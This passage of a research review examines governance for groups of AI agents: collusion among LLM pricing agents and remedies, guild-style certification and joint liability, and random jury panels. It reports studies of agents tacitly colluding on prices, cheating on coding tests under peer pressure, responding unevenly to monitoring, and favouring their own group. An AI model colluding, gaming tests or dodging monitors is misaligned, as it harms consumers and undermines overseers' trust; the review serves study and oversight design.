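| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Unequal patience and unequal data weakened collusion, because each seller could rely less on the other's response. A difference in model size did not weaken it; the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

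*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested small models from four companies in a market with four sellers. When all four sellers ran on Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. Gemini sellers captured 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24%, and GPT sellers none, as their prices rose so high that they lost customers. Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others, because cutting its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs could raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34.

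Mixing the models did not reduce collusion overall. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and adding Gemini tended to raise prices. Among the three models that colluded, Gemini set the highest prices but earned the least, because the others charged slightly less and took its customers. A regulator that punished only the firm that led the price increases would therefore miss the firms that gained most.

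Keppo and colleagues found little collusion among five sellers, but Lee found a lot among four. The two studies used different models and measures, so it would be unwise to assume that six firms are enough to keep a market competitive.

What the agents can see also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which should push prices down to cost. Agents kept prices high when they set a price every round after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of their own profits and set a range of likely prices every 25 rounds. The two setups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from hiding rivals' prices.

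### Remedies for collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures governments use against cartels into five groups and proposes a version of each for agents.

| Measure | Version for agents | Evidence with software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Penalties, fewer tools, exclusion | Experiments with language models and simpler algorithms |
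| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report | Theory |
| Monitoring and auditing | Logs, statistical checks, random audits | Some experiments, with mixed results |
| Market design | Sealed bids, less data on rivals, new entrants | Several experiments on individual features |
| Governance | Separate overseers, rotation, a human shutdown switch | Mostly proposals |

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies using two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and the prompt from Fish and colleagues that had produced the highest prices. Its index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

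| Remedy | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning in the prompt | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and the agents saw only their reduced profits. The damages worked well, but the formula relied on the true competitive price, which Garra could calculate because he knew exactly how customers would respond. A real regulator would have to estimate it. The third seller charged roughly the old competitive price and pulled the other two sellers' prices below the new competitive price, which may be more pressure than a healthy market needs. Someone would also have to run and pay for that seller. Each remedy was tested in only seven runs, all with one model, so the ranking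 of the remedies is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Warnings alone do not always reduce collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that agents on GPT-5 Mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, and Garra's warning cut the index by more than half, but the written prohibition in the Cournot experiment did not reliably help. Penalties reduced collusion in both experiments that used them. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation of simpler pricing algorithms in which collusion approached zero as the penalty increased.

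Offering leniency to cartel members who confess works among people because each member fears that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. One proposal for pricing algorithms would guarantee the income of the first agent to cut its price, paying out only if the others retaliated. This has some promise with agents that keep prices high to avoid a price war, since they would no longer lose income by starting one. But two agents could take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward, and agents that reached high prices without agreeing to may have nothing to confess.

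Monitoring prices and bids is a more promising way to prevent collusion than reading what the agents write. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and concluded that checking agents' stated reasoning is not enough by itself.

Idowu and colleagues recommend using models from different companies, so that agents are less likely to settle on the same high price. Lee's later results suggest that this does little by itself. Limiting what agents know about their rivals looks better supported, and regulators have used this approach with human-run companies. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing price increases they were not committed to.

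This remedy conflicts with the open meter that protects the pool against a dishonest operator. If every firm can see every bid as it arrives, members of a bidding ring can check that their partners are keeping to the deal. The pool could send full records to an outside auditor immediately, give each firm its own records, and publish the rest later as totals. The firms could still detect a dishonest operator, but more slowly.

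### Costs to outsiders and sudden crashes

A market can harm people outside it even when no one colludes. If the pool's agents send millions of requests to a public website, the website's owner bears a cost that none of the bids include. Tomašev and colleagues give the carbon footprint of running agents as another example. They also point out that an auction leaves out people who have no agent to bid for them. The market operator could add a charge for known harms, but someone outside the market has to set its size.

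A more ambitious idea is to create demand for things that ordinary buyers don't pay for. In what Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy, a public body would set a goal such as reducing plastic pollution, and agents would earn currency for contributing to it. Critics of mission-based policy in human economies say it tends to oversimplify problems, pick winners in advance and damage other goals. Agents may also find ways to earn the currency without doing the useful work.

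Markets can also fail faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents negotiating at high speed could cause a similar collapse, and that in a permeable economy the damage would spread to people. Their main safeguard is to keep agent currencies partly separate from ordinary money. Idowu and colleagues want human operators to be able to freeze the market. Neither paper reports a test of these measures with language-model agents.

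The simplest protection for the pool is to slow the market down. The pool could collect bids for an hour and settle them all at once, so that no agent gains from reacting a second faster. It could also cap how much a firm can spend in a day. If firms can't buy credits with cash, they could lose computing time in a runaway bidding contest, but not money. A firm with a real emergency couldn't buy extra credits, though, so it would have to draw on the pool's reserve.

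## Guilds: entry tests, shared reputation and joint liability

The winner of an auction may still do bad work or break the rules, and a buyer often can't tell beforehand which bidders will. A guild addresses this by vouching for its members. It is an association that controls entry to a trade, sets the trade's standards and takes responsibility for the members it admits.

### What guilds did

For centuries, anyone who wanted to practise a craft or trade in most European towns needed a licence from its guild. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes how a craftsman usually qualified. He worked for years as an apprentice to a guild master, for little or no pay, and then often as a journeyman, whom masters hired by the day. Before he could work on his own, he might also have to pass an examination or make a "masterpiece" for the guild to judge.

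Guild inspectors checked goods such as cloth and put a seal on those that met the standard. Guilds also bargained with rulers, who gave them the sole right to make or sell certain goods in an area. Some ran courts for disputes between members.

### One merchant's debt and a whole town's trade

Medieval merchants lent money to strangers from distant towns, although no impartial court had power over both sides. The economist Avner Greif calls the arrangement that made this possible the community responsibility system. He explains it in *History Lessons* (2006) and gives the details in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*.

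Suppose a merchant from Pisa didn't repay a loan he took out in Florence, and the lender complained to the court there. If the court found the complaint valid, it seized the goods of any Pisan merchants in the city and demanded compensation from Pisa. Pisa's court checked the claim itself, paid the compensation and recovered the money from the defaulter. Florence then released the goods. The system linked self-governing towns, but guilds often handled the disputes for them.

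Each court favoured its own people, but the system gave it a reason to treat outsiders fairly. Pisa's court had to weigh one merchant's profit against the future trade of all Pisan merchants in Florence. As long as that trade and the seized goods were worth more than the compensation and the cost of the dispute, it was in Pisa's interest to punish him. The threat of punishment deterred even a merchant about to retire, who had no future trade to lose. The lender needed to know only the borrower's name and town, and the town's lodgings and scribes abroad helped to prove both.

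Rules of this kind appear in 33 of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made before 1300. By 1256 they were also in the charters of English towns that held 65% of the urban population. Some English boroughs paid the foreign creditor from their own funds and then charged the debtor double.

Ogilvie accepts that such reprisals happened but doubts that trade depended on them. Reprisals exposed innocent merchants to losses, and in 1191 Scandinavian and German merchants demanded that Russian rulers outlaw them. She argues that trade relied mainly on written records, pledges and public courts open to everyone. The two historians also disagree about the Champagne fairs. Ogilvie credits the local ruler, who protected all merchants. Greif points out that the fairs could exclude a defaulter's whole town, and that the French king restored this system in 1326 after concluding that control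 by royal officials had reduced trade.

Greif agrees that joint liability became too costly. As towns grew, it became easier to lie about where one came from, and rich merchants with goods abroad had the most to lose from other people's debts. England abolished joint liability for debts in 1275, but according to a statute of 1283, lenders had become poor because they had no quick way to recover their money. Joint liability therefore looks most useful where no court or platform covers both sides. Greif also found it only where a breach was easy to verify, such as an unpaid debt, and not where someone had wide freedom in how to do a job, as AI agents do in much of the work people give them.

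### Guilds as cartels

Ogilvie's main argument is that guilds served their members at the expense of everyone else. They kept rivals out, raised prices and gave rulers a share of the profits in return for enforcement. In the sixteenth century, the grocers' guild in Paris charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master.

Guilds often neglected training and inspection as well. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had completed a proper apprenticeship. A third were masters' sons who had not been apprentices, and a quarter entered through special "privileges". A German inspector wrote in 1660 that guild members sealed cloth badly and that anyone who mentioned it made enemies. Another German guild refused to seal one member's rough cloth, even though his customers wanted it, because his low prices hurt the other members.

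Other historians argue that guilds helped customers judge quality, passed on skills and rewarded inventors. Ogilvie accepts that guilds sometimes did these things, but she finds that similar industries without guilds often did at least as well. Places without guilds differed in other ways too, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of guilds. Still, she has many of them, and Greif himself says that merchant guilds that began by protecting property later used their power to block competition. A designer should assume that a guild of agents would also come to block competition unless someone outside it could intervene.

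### A guild made of software

| What guilds did | Version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested entrants | Tests of skill and rule-following before admission | The operator can change the agent afterwards |
| Inspected work | Signed records of each job and its outcome | A signature doesn't prove that the work was good |
| Answered for debts | A common bond, paid in by the agents' owners | Careful owners pay for careless ones |
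| Expelled members | Loss of the guild's certificate and of access to work | The operator can return with a new agent |
| Bargained as one | Common terms for customers | Common terms can turn into price-fixing |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that would cover the first two rows. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without human approval and how it handles sensitive data. Other agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked one. Chan and colleagues warn that a certificate should cover only what testers can establish, and that claims about future behaviour may go out of date. They do not settle how customers can confirm that a certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with.

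An agent has little of its own to lose, so expulsion deters little unless it hurts the agent's owner. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents built to value their own money or freedom could turn against their principals. The owner must also be unable to start again with a clean record. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that a replacement agent might need an existing organisation to accept it, and that the organisation would risk collective punishment if the agent caused harm. For smaller breaches, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each counterparty restrict the offender in proportion to the breach and lift the restrictions once the offender has put things right.

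### The Agent Guild service

A service called Agent Guild has published a draft standard for reputations that agents can carry from one platform to another. Each agent is identified by a cryptographic key. After a job, the parties can add a record listing the customer, the worker, the outcome, the payment and a fingerprint of the finished work. Each record also contains the fingerprint of the previous record, so later changes can be detected.

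The service uses these records to calculate a trust score from 0 to 100 and a recommendation to hire, use caution or avoid. It puts both into a signed "passport" that soon expires. An agent's grade for its own work doesn't count towards the score, and payment alone is not evidence of quality. Anyone can challenge a record by putting up a stake, and the record then counts for less until someone settles the dispute. The draft still leaves open the rules for settling disputes and taking stakes.

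Despite its name, this is closer to a reputation register than to a guild. The standard describes no entry test, common bond or expulsion, and it doesn't require an agent's key to be linked to a legal owner. It also contains no measurements of whether the passports lead to better choices.

### Why one member would watch another

A common bond is supposed to make members watch each other. Suppose a member gains 10 by cheating and the guild catches it with probability 0.2. If caught, it keeps the 10 but forfeits 30. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so it gains 4 on average by cheating. If the member knows that a peer is watching, and this raises the probability of being caught to 0.5, the expected loss is 15 and it loses 5 on average by cheating.

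Now suppose that every peer forfeits 5 when the guild catches a member. If nobody watches, the member cheats and each peer expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1. If one peer visibly watches, the member doesn't cheat and nobody forfeits anything. A peer therefore gains by watching at any cost below 1, though it gains more if another peer watches instead.

As a result, all of the peers may skip watching. Suppose watching costs 0.5 and each peer decides independently, with the probability that makes watching and not watching equally good for it. The chance that none of the others watches must then be 0.5. With two peers, each skips watching half the time, so both skip it 25% of the time. With four peers, each skips it 79% of the time (the cube root of 0.5), and all four skip it 40% of the time. It would be better to appoint a monitor and share the cost. Four peers expect to lose 4 between them, so they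 gain by sharing any cost below that.

Joint liability also gives peers a reason to hide any cheating they find, because a peer that reports it forfeits 5, while one that stays silent may lose nothing. If members expect their peers to stay silent, monitoring does little to deter them from cheating. The guild could exempt the peer that reports from the penalty, or send the monitor's readings directly to someone outside the guild.

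It also makes little sense to charge a member for a breach it could neither see nor stop. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) approaches this problem by dividing control among agents. In its example, three agents control six factories that discharge a pollutant in turn, with control divided so that two agents are responsible if the fish in any lake die. Each agent can then act as a safety net for the others. This is a mathematical result about responsibility, not a test of how agents behave.

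### The nearest experiments

There seems to be no experiment in which agents pass an entry test, share a bond and can expel one another. The closest studies test parts of a guild separately.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested how much one team member's example affects the others. The study put 1,260 agents, running on seven models, into 420 teams of three. Each agent got a coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass them all. A scripted fourth teammate then posted one of two messages or stayed silent.

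| The fourth teammate | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Said it had cheated and that everyone did | 66.2% |
| Stayed silent | 62.9% |
| Said it had left the test failing and reported it | 55.7% |

An honest teammate reduced cheating, but more than half of the agents still cheated. When the teammate was dishonest, 13.7% of the agents that cheated excused it as normal, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. The teammate made a difference only for models that did not already lean firmly towards cheating or honesty. A guild should therefore test how an agent behaves under pressure before admitting it, because honest teammates will do little to change its behaviour. The agents had no shared money at stake, so the experiment doesn't show whether joint liability would strengthen the teammate's influence.

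Evidence is mixed on whether agents behave better when they know someone is watching. In *Truthgate* (2026), a monitoring notice cut one model's cheating from 22 of 60 coding tasks to 8. But when Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor read the team chat, agents in those teams broke the rule against discussing their tasks twice as often as agents in the other teams. In their earlier study, a notice about audits of the agents' files had only weak effects on cheating.

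Agents can also keep track of each other's reliability. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes groups of five in which agents rate one another, giving their own experience more weight than others' reports. Each agent has its own rating, whereas the members of a guild share a single reputation to protect. Expulsion by vote may be harder to get working, since the agents in Rehm's fishery rarely agreed to exile a named member.

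### When a certificate attracts the untrustworthy

Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may be incompetent or captured, citing TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used automated tests to check about half a million popular sites for junk mail, unwanted software and similar problems.

| Sites | Number | Failed the tests |
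|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a privacy seal from its rival BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found the opposite for TRUSTe, whose seal was on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. This is adverse selection. A seal is especially useful to a site that people have reason to distrust, so when seals are easy to get, untrustworthy sites seek them out.

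TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves and on complaints from users. The sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it revoked only two seals in ten years. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Edelman's tests covered some things outside TRUSTe's rules, such as the volume of email, and he sat on the advisory board of the firm that supplied the data. But the US consumer regulator, the FTC (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013.

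BBBOnLine made more detailed checks and required each site to belong to a local branch. Its result was better, but the sample of sites was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The checks were also slow, and the scheme eventually closed to new applicants. A guild that tests agents properly would probably be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't.

A common bond would do more than reputation alone to keep certifiers honest, because the guild would lose money as soon as someone proved a breach. In the essay *The Guild Mark*, mantecanaut, who runs a service that checks agents' prompts and outputs for a small fee, argues that agents will reinvent guilds because anyone who vouches for others has something to lose. TRUSTe also had a reputation to lose, but Edelman suggests that its trustworthy early members gave its seal a good name, and that users were slow to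 learn and kept trusting it as worse sites joined.

### Newcomers and insiders

But the bond also makes it riskier to admit anyone new. In the illustration above, every peer loses 1 on average for each unwatched cheat, so members have an honest reason to refuse a capable agent with no record. They also have a selfish reason, because the newcomer would compete with them. If they refuse it, the newcomer can't get the work it needs to build a record. The guild could offer trial membership, with small jobs and a larger deposit from the newcomer's owner, and let someone outside the guild decide when the trial ends.

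Inspectors from inside the guild may be too lenient with its members, as they often were in the towns Ogilvie studied. Agent inspectors could be lenient too, since Chen found that agents come to favour their own group. Customers or an outside body should therefore recheck a sample of approved work. The entry test should also measure results rather than prescribe a model or method, since Ogilvie describes guilds that shut out better techniques by fixing how members made their goods.

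### A guild for the shared pool

In the shared-pool case, a guild would test each agent before it could use the pool's computing time. The test could check whether the agent stops at its quota, estimates the length of its jobs honestly and obeys an order to halt. A certificate would cover one version of an agent and lapse when the firm changed the underlying model. To see whether the test works, the pool could then repeat Edelman's comparison and check whether certified agents commit fewer breaches than agents on trial.

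Joint liability would be a mistake for breaches inside the pool. If one firm's agents take too much computing time, the other five firms have already lost some of theirs, and a shared penalty would add to that loss. The loss already gives them enough reason to watch the meter. Joint liability among one firm's five agents would add nothing, because the same owner would pay every penalty.

A common bond makes more sense when the pool deals with outsiders. Suppose another pool lends 60 hours of computing time to one firm, which doesn't return them. The lender could refuse to lend to any of the six firms until it gets its 60 hours back. The pool would return the hours from the common bond and deduct them from the defaulter's later allocations. If the defaulter left while it still owed 30 hours, the other five firms would lose 6 hours each. They would accept that loss only if they valued being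 able to borrow again more, so they should limit how much any one firm can borrow in the pool's name.

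## Sortition: choosing decision-makers by lot

Guild inspectors tend to be lenient with fellow members, and agents that elect a manager tend to keep re-electing it. Sortition avoids both problems by choosing decision-makers at random and replacing them often. People have long used it, and some blockchains use it to choose the computers that approve transactions. But there seems to be no published experiment in which language-model agents govern themselves by lot, so the case for it rests on history, probability and studies of how AI judges vote.

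### Why Athens used lots

Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lottery among its citizens, usually for one-year terms. Officials had to pass a check before they took office and an audit when they left. Athenians elected their generals, whose work called for experience.

Modern supporters give two main reasons for choosing decision-makers by lot. One is that a large random panel resembles the population it comes from, without anyone having to decide who is representative. The other is that nobody can corrupt the members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be.

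Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, thinks resistance to corruption is the better reason for sortition. He says powerful interests can influence officials by getting sympathetic people elected or appointed, by offering officials a better career, or by relying on the biases that members of a political class share. A lottery prevents the first of these, and ordinary people who serve for only a few days are less exposed to the other two.

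Critics of legislatures chosen by lot object that randomly chosen citizens know little about making laws, so they depend on the staff who brief them and set their agenda. Anyone trying to capture the legislature would then target the staff. Bagg accepts this objection and would instead give a random panel a narrow question, much like a jury's, such as whether officials favoured a private interest in one decision. The standard would be fixed in advance and an advocate for each side would supply the information, so members would need days of preparation instead of years.

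Only part of this argument applies to AI agents. A lottery still stops a firm from choosing who sits on the panel. But an agent works for its owner before, during and after its service, so it may favour its own firm even if it was chosen by lot. Agents built on one model may also share blind spots, as members of a political class do. A lottery among agents therefore needs rules about who can sit on which case.

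### How to draw a panel

The organisers first need to list the eligible agents, with each one's owner and underlying model. They must close this list, called the pool, before anyone knows the random number used for the draw. Otherwise someone could work out which new agents would win and register them.

The random number should come from a source that no member controls and every member can check. A common tool is a verifiable random function, which produces a number together with a proof that nobody chose it. A published program then uses the number to select the panel, and anyone can rerun the program to confirm the result.

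Agents should not draw the lot themselves. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that agents left to choose at random often chose predictably or made the same choices as other agents. When software supplied a random number, four models followed it in 383 of 384 answers.

The program can also stratify the draw by dividing the pool into groups and limiting how many seats each group gets. In the shared-pool case, the obvious ways to group agents are by owner and by model.

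Some members will drop out. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) introduces a method for picking citizens' assembly panels that are likely to stay balanced even if several members leave for the same reason. Agents could also drop out together, for example if an outage at one company stops every agent that runs on its model.

Agents are easier to replace at short notice than people, so a simpler method may be enough. The program could put the whole pool in random order and fill an empty seat with the next agent that fits the limits. If it redrew the whole panel instead, a firm that disliked the other members could force a new draw by withdrawing its agent.

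### Equal chances under quotas

Fixing the number of seats for each group can conflict with giving every agent the same chance. Suppose that 24 of the 30 agents run on model X and six on model Y, and that a panel of five must have three X agents and two Y agents. An X agent has a 12.5% chance of a seat (3/24) and a Y agent has a 33% chance (2/6). A firm could improve its chances by falsely claiming that its agents run on Y, so whoever runs the pool should check each agent's model instead of taking the owner's word.

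Citizens' assemblies have the same problem, because some groups volunteer more than others. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes the algorithms that many assemblies now use. These set up a lottery over complete panels that all meet the quotas, and make the volunteers' chances of selection as nearly equal as possible.

Lotteries that give every candidate an equal chance of selection can still differ in which candidates are likely to serve together. Suppose that three of six firms will sit on a panel. The organisers could toss a coin to seat either firms A, B and C or firms D, E and F, or they could draw one of the 20 possible panels at random. Both methods give every firm an even chance of a seat. But if A and B collude, they have a majority half the time under the coin toss, compared with 4 times in 20 under the full draw.

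The widely used algorithms have a milder version of the coin-toss problem, because they spread the lottery over only a few panels. De Azevedo and Gölz's MaxEntropy makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Drawing members at random and redrawing the whole panel until it meets the quotas would give the same result, but MaxEntropy is far faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real assembly lotteries, and the other eight had unusually many quotas. A second version lets organisers set each person's chance of selection and makes the draw as random as those chances allow.

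### What a hostile firm can win

Suppose a hostile firm owns five of the thirty agents in the pool, and a panel of five is drawn by lot without any limits. Of the 142,506 possible panels, the firm has three seats in 3,000 (10 ways to choose its agents times 300 ways to choose the others), four seats in 125 and all five in one. It therefore has a majority in 3,126 panels, or 2.2%.

The table shows how this chance changes with the size of the panel and the number of hostile agents.

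| Panel size | One firm with 5 of 30 agents | Two colluding firms with 10 of 30 | One firm with 15 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 19% | 26% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 14% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 10% | 19% |

Registering ten more agents makes the firm about twelve times as likely to control a panel of five. A larger panel protects well against a small minority but much less well against a large one.

Even a small risk adds up over many draws. If a new panel of five were drawn every week, a firm with five of the thirty agents in the pool would have a 68% chance of controlling at least one panel in a year. Each panel should therefore decide only one case, with a limit on the penalty it can impose.

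A limit of one seat per firm works better than a larger panel. The hostile firm then gets at most one of the five seats, however many agents it registers, and two colluding firms get at most two. Three colluding firms would still have a majority half the time, when the firm without a seat is not one of theirs. The limit also depends on knowing who really owns each agent.

### Lotteries on blockchains

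Blockchains usually have no record of who owns each identity, so many of them select participants at random with chances proportional to their stake, the money they have locked up. The blockchain design in *Albatross* (2019) uses this method to choose the computers that produce new blocks. Splitting a stake among several identities doesn't improve a participant's chances, but having more money to lock up does.

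Algorand, a blockchain that has run since 2019, also keeps the draw secret at first. Each participant combines a secret key with a public number to produce a kind of lottery ticket. Winners reveal their tickets, with proof that the tickets are genuine, only when they vote, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe until they have voted.

*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) applies the same idea to disputes. Its design follows Kleros, a service that has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019 with randomly drawn jurors. In the paper's example, a client and a developer disagree about whether the developer finished some work, and a program holds the $2,000 payment in digital currency. Three jurors read the evidence, submit sealed votes and then reveal them. Jurors who agree with the final ruling earn a fee, and those who disagree lose part of their stake. The case takes about four days and costs $15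 plus transaction fees.

Either side can appeal to a larger panel of up to 31 jurors. In a large pool, an attacker with a quarter of the stake, spread over many identities, would control about 16% of three-member panels but only about 0.1% of 31-member ones. By contrast, a system called UMA has no drawn jury and weights votes by wealth. Schuh describes a 2025 UMA vote in which one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million betting market.

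Accord's jurors are publicly known after the draw, so an attacker has time to bribe them. Schuh advises against using the system for any dispute worth more than it would cost to capture the panel.

### Juries of AI agents

The closest system with AI decision-makers is GenLayer, a blockchain on which every participant runs a language model. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* explains that a verifiable random function picks five participants for each case. One proposes an answer and the others vote on it. Anyone can appeal, and GenLayer then draws a new, larger group.

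GenLayer's main application is Internet Court, which 27 companies launched on 10 July 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). It is for disputes between agents that trade on people's behalf, for example over a sofa that arrives in the wrong colour. Forbes Croatia's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* reported that its use was still limited, and gave the example of a social platform that uses GenLayer to assess disputed pictures.

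These juries decide single cases for outsiders, which is different from a group of agents governing itself by lot. GenLayer also doesn't compare random selection with election or appointment in its own descriptions. The voting study by Zhao and colleagues is a little more relevant because it tested a randomly chosen ballot, in effect a randomly drawn panel of one. With GPT-4, that ballot was less accurate than a vote of all ten agents.

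### The jury theorem and its weak point

GenLayer justifies its juries with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) sets out its conditions: one of two options is correct, every voter has the same chance of choosing it, that chance is above one half, and the voters judge independently. Under these conditions, the probability that a majority vote is correct rises towards certainty as the group grows.

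If each voter is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78% of the time, a panel of five 84% and a panel of nine 90%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a panel of five does worse than a single voter, at 32%.

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether an agent exceeded its quota. How large the quota should be is mostly a matter of conflicting interests. This limit is another reason to prefer the narrow tasks Bagg recommends.

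Agents often fail to meet the independence condition. However, *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), an essay defending GenLayer's design, argues that copies of one model vote independently if each uses a different random seed (the number that starts its random choices). It compares their votes to repeated rolls of one biased die.

The comparison works for a single question, but the bias changes from one question to the next. If the model misunderstands a case, nearly every copy will give the same wrong answer, and a larger panel will only make that answer look more certain. The essay acknowledges that shared bias remains and suggests giving the copies different roles, such as lawyer or auditor.

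Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models check facts, mathematics and code. They estimated the correlation between the judgements behind the votes, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Repeated votes from one model typically had a correlation of about 1, and taking the majority of three such votes brought almost no improvement. Open models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6.

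Li and Hai also worked out how often an extremely large panel would still be wrong:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here p is the chance that one agent is right, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, the error is 25% even with an unlimited number of agents. Five independent agents with the same p would do better.

### How many independent votes a panel has

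Another way to measure the overlap is to calculate how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, this number is approximately n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By this measure, adding equally correlated judges could never raise the figure above 2.6 (1/0.39). The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

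Stronger models do not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels whose judges picked the better answer in each of the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average judge | Majority vote | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges on five small open models | 63% | 60% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93% | 1.4 |
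| Six leading models and five small open ones | 78% | 92% | 3.8 |

The three strong judges came from different companies but made many of the same mistakes. They were still the most accurate panel on the first set of questions, so greater independence didn't make up for weaker judges. On a second set, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel scored highest, at 71% against 68% for the three strong judges. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models shared more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

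AI panels seem to be much less diverse than human ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old.

Stratifying by model should help somewhat, because copies of one model clearly make a poor jury. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) says that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent when all the judges get the same prompt. Testing candidates on past cases with known answers could directly measure how much their errors overlap.

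### Expertise, incentives and chance

A lottery can pass over the best-qualified member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A competence test before the draw would keep out the weakest agents. Accord, for example, lets a court admit only jurors with a certain credential, but this gives whoever issues the credential power over who can serve.

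Giving extra weight to more accurate members seems to help only a little. Kohli found that weighting and similar methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Changing the number of votes needed for a decision looks more useful. Li and Hai chose this number according to how serious each kind of mistake was, which reduced their measure of loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for shared errors raised the reduction to about 16%. In the pool, a panel might need more votes to suspend an agent than to warn it.

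A panel member who serves once doesn't have to please voters to keep the post, as an elected official does. Bagg would see this as an advantage, since nobody can tempt the member with another term. The Athenians held officials to account through audits. People could similarly recheck a random sample of agents' verdicts and penalise the owner of any agent that had plainly ignored the evidence.

Accord pays jurors who agree with the final ruling, which is riskier when the jurors are agents. This rewards a juror for predicting the majority, so agents running on the same model could all make the same mistake and be paid for agreeing.

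Small panels are also unpredictable. If 60% of a large group supports a plan, a random panel of five will have a majority against it 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) shows that the panel size needed for a given level of accuracy does not depend on the size of the population. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many members. A random panel could therefore save a lot of work in a society of 10,000 agents, but much less in one of thirty, where everyone can vote.

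### A panel for the shared pool

The six firms have little reason to let a random panel set quotas, since six votes are easy to count. A random panel is more useful for disputes about a particular job, because these disputes may come up every day and often have a correct answer.

Suppose firm A accuses firm B's agent of inventing an urgent deadline. The program would exclude both firms and draw three of the other four. One agent from each would sit on the panel, and no more than two could run on the same model. Both sides would submit evidence, and the panel would cast sealed votes. Two votes would be enough for a warning, but a suspension would need all three.

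If two of the four remaining firms were colluding, both would be on the panel half the time. The unanimity rule would stop them from suspending an innocent agent, but they could still protect a guilty one or issue an unfair warning. Either side should therefore be able to appeal to people from firms outside the dispute, who can ask to see the job's records.

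## Governance forms compared on the same tasks, and combined

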